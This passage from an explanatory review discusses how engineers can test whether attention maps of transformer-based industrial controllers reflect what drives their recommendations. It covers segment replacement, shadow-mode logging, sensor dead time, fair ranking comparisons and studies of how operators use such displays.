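Safety limits can also hide a difference between the full controller and the version without attention. The hotel controller can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from its last position. If the valve is at 40%, a request for 65% from the full controller and a request for 90% from the other version both move it to 50%. The engineer should therefore compare the requests before the limits apply.

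Ali and colleagues ran their controller on 104 cooling units in shadow mode, which logs the controller's recommendations without carrying them out. Shadow mode is a safe way to compare single recommendations, but it can't show whether the differences would add up over time, because the existing controller still determines the next readings.

Replacing segments takes little computation. Testing 20 replacements for each of six segments at 200 moments requires the controller to calculate 24,000 actions. The traffic-signal controller in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* takes 2.3 milliseconds per decision, and at that speed the test would take under a minute.

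Realistic alternatives are hard to find because a substitute segment should join smoothly to the readings before and after it. Suppose each of five sensors matches closely enough 10% of the time, independently of the others. Three years of one-minute records would then contain about 16 matches, and with seven sensors they would probably contain none. Correlations between sensors would produce more matches, but because readings change slowly, many would come from neighbouring minutes of the same episode. Most matches would also come from quiet periods, when a replacement changes little.

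A simulator can generate more alternatives, but its errors then affect the test. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, warn that a simulator can predict past data well and still wrongly predict that unsafe changes to a plant's operation are safe. Rejecting changes unlike anything in the records does not fully solve this, since some unsafe changes resemble past operation. They added a check that simulates the same plan with the time divided in different ways and looks for disagreement between the results. It caught only about half (93 of 187) of the plans that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe for nitrous oxide emissions.

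The target return, if the controller has one, is much easier to change because the operator sets it. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, lowering the target from 100 to −400 lengthened emergency vehicles' journeys from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds and cut other vehicles' delays from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds. This shows, without examining attention weights, that the controller depends on its target.

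Changing the pressure and temperature readings together shows the operator whether a real pressure rise would have altered the recommendation, while changing only the pressure reading shows whether a faulty sensor would have done so. Someone who knows the process has to group the sensors, and even four groups have 15 possible combinations. Changing a whole group also can't show which sensor within it mattered.

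A small effect from removing a sensor is also hard to interpret. When Simethy and colleagues removed sensors from the history given to their wastewater simulator, the prediction error for the variables they monitored rose by at most 10%, possibly because the remaining sensors duplicated information from the removed ones.

### Allowing for dead time

Some edits to a sensor history require changes to later readings. If an engineer edits the valve position recorded ten minutes ago and the dead time is six minutes, the readings from the last four minutes should change too. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*, propose a way to record such delays. Before training, a language model extracts from the plant's documents which readings each action affects, in which direction and after what range of delays. The controller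 then pairs an action with a later reading only if the time between them falls in that range. Zong and colleagues point out that such a pairing does not prove a causal effect.

A written delay may also be wrong for the current conditions. If the pipe between the valve and the sensor holds 600 litres, liquid takes 6 minutes to pass through it at 100 litres a minute and 12 minutes at 50. At the lower flow rate, an edit based on the 6-minute delay would make the temperature respond before the liquid could reach the sensor.

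Making a history fully realistic conflicts with isolating the effect of one segment. If the pressure had not risen 15 minutes ago, the controller would have acted differently, and later temperatures and pressures would have changed. Simulating these effects changes several segments at once, so the engineer can no longer attribute the result to one of them.

Running both versions is best. Editing one segment alone tests what the controller used in its calculation, while simulating everything that follows shows what the plant and controller would have done without the event. The second version is slower because each run must cover the dead time and the plant's settling time, so the engineer might use it only for edits that had a large effect in the first.

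### Comparing changes with attention ranks

For each segment, the engineer can average the size of the change in the recommended move over the 20 replacements, then compare the segments' ranking by this average with their ranking by attention. A random ranking of six segments would put the most influential one first in about 33 of the 200 moments, so the display has to do clearly better than that. Twenty moments from a single disturbance provide largely the same information, so the effective sample is smaller than 200.

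The comparison must also use matching units. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that in one driving scene, road tokens got about 52% of the attention, partly because there were so many of them, so it also reports each category's attention divided by its share of the tokens. In a plant, if 30 pressure tokens get 1% of the attention each and one laboratory sample gets 10%, pressure ranks first in total but the sample ranks first per token. The engineer should compare pressure's total attention with the effect of replacing all the pressure readings, and its attention per token with the effect of replacing a single reading.

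As the tank example showed, the ranking of the readings also depends on how much each one is changed. For controller A, changing each reading by 1 point would give the same ranking as attention. After the jump to 60%, replacing each reading with a normal value would rank the newest one first, although it has only 10% of the attention. An operator who wants to know why the valve just moved needs the second ranking.

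### Unfamiliar operating points

Testing a controller under familiar conditions may show little about how it uses its history. Smith and colleagues also tested a fixed controller designed for the average masses and pole length in the training data. It stabilised 78% of familiar systems, so the transformer's 86% is only weak evidence that it used its history to adapt to each one. The fixed controller stabilised none of the systems with poles lighter and shorter than those in training. With longer histories, the transformer succeeded on these systems more often than on familiar ones, which is better evidence that it adapted.

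With heavier and longer poles, the transformer's success fell when its history reached the full 50 steps. Smith and colleagues suggest that the extra history may have introduced misleading correlations. In a plant, an attention map could therefore reflect useful history at normal load and harmful history at an unusual load.

Unusual loads are hard to test because the logs contain few examples of them and a simulator is least reliable where it has the least data. Test results also go out of date when the controller learns. The hotel controller in *From Data to Valves* can train on new data every night and replace itself if the new version passes its checks. If a transformer controller did the same, someone would have to repeat at least part of the test after every replacement.

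### Whether operators would benefit

Even a display that passed all these tests might not help the people who use it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) presents saliency maps, which highlight influential inputs, for a simulated agent steering an aircraft around a no-fly zone. It interprets the maps as showing that the agent balanced safety and progress during the first 140 steps and focused on its target from step 200 onwards. This reading of one episode is plausible, but it doesn't show whether an air traffic controller could use the maps to predict the next manoeuvre or recognise a bad one.

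A study of the steam-valve display could measure both. Operators would see recorded histories and predict the next valve move, some with the correct attention map, some with no map and some with a map from another moment. The wrong map is included because any map might encourage operators to look longer at the readings. If they predicted equally well with the wrong map, the information in the correct one would not have helped them.

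The operators would then see the recommendation and decide whether to override it. Some cases would need a faulty sensor or a controller error, since otherwise a display that led operators to accept every recommendation would look successful. The researchers should count missed errors and unnecessary overrides separately. If only 1% of the cases contained a fault, a session of 100 cases would include about one, so the study would need a much higher fault rate than a real plant has. Operators might then be more suspicious than they are at work and override the controller more often.
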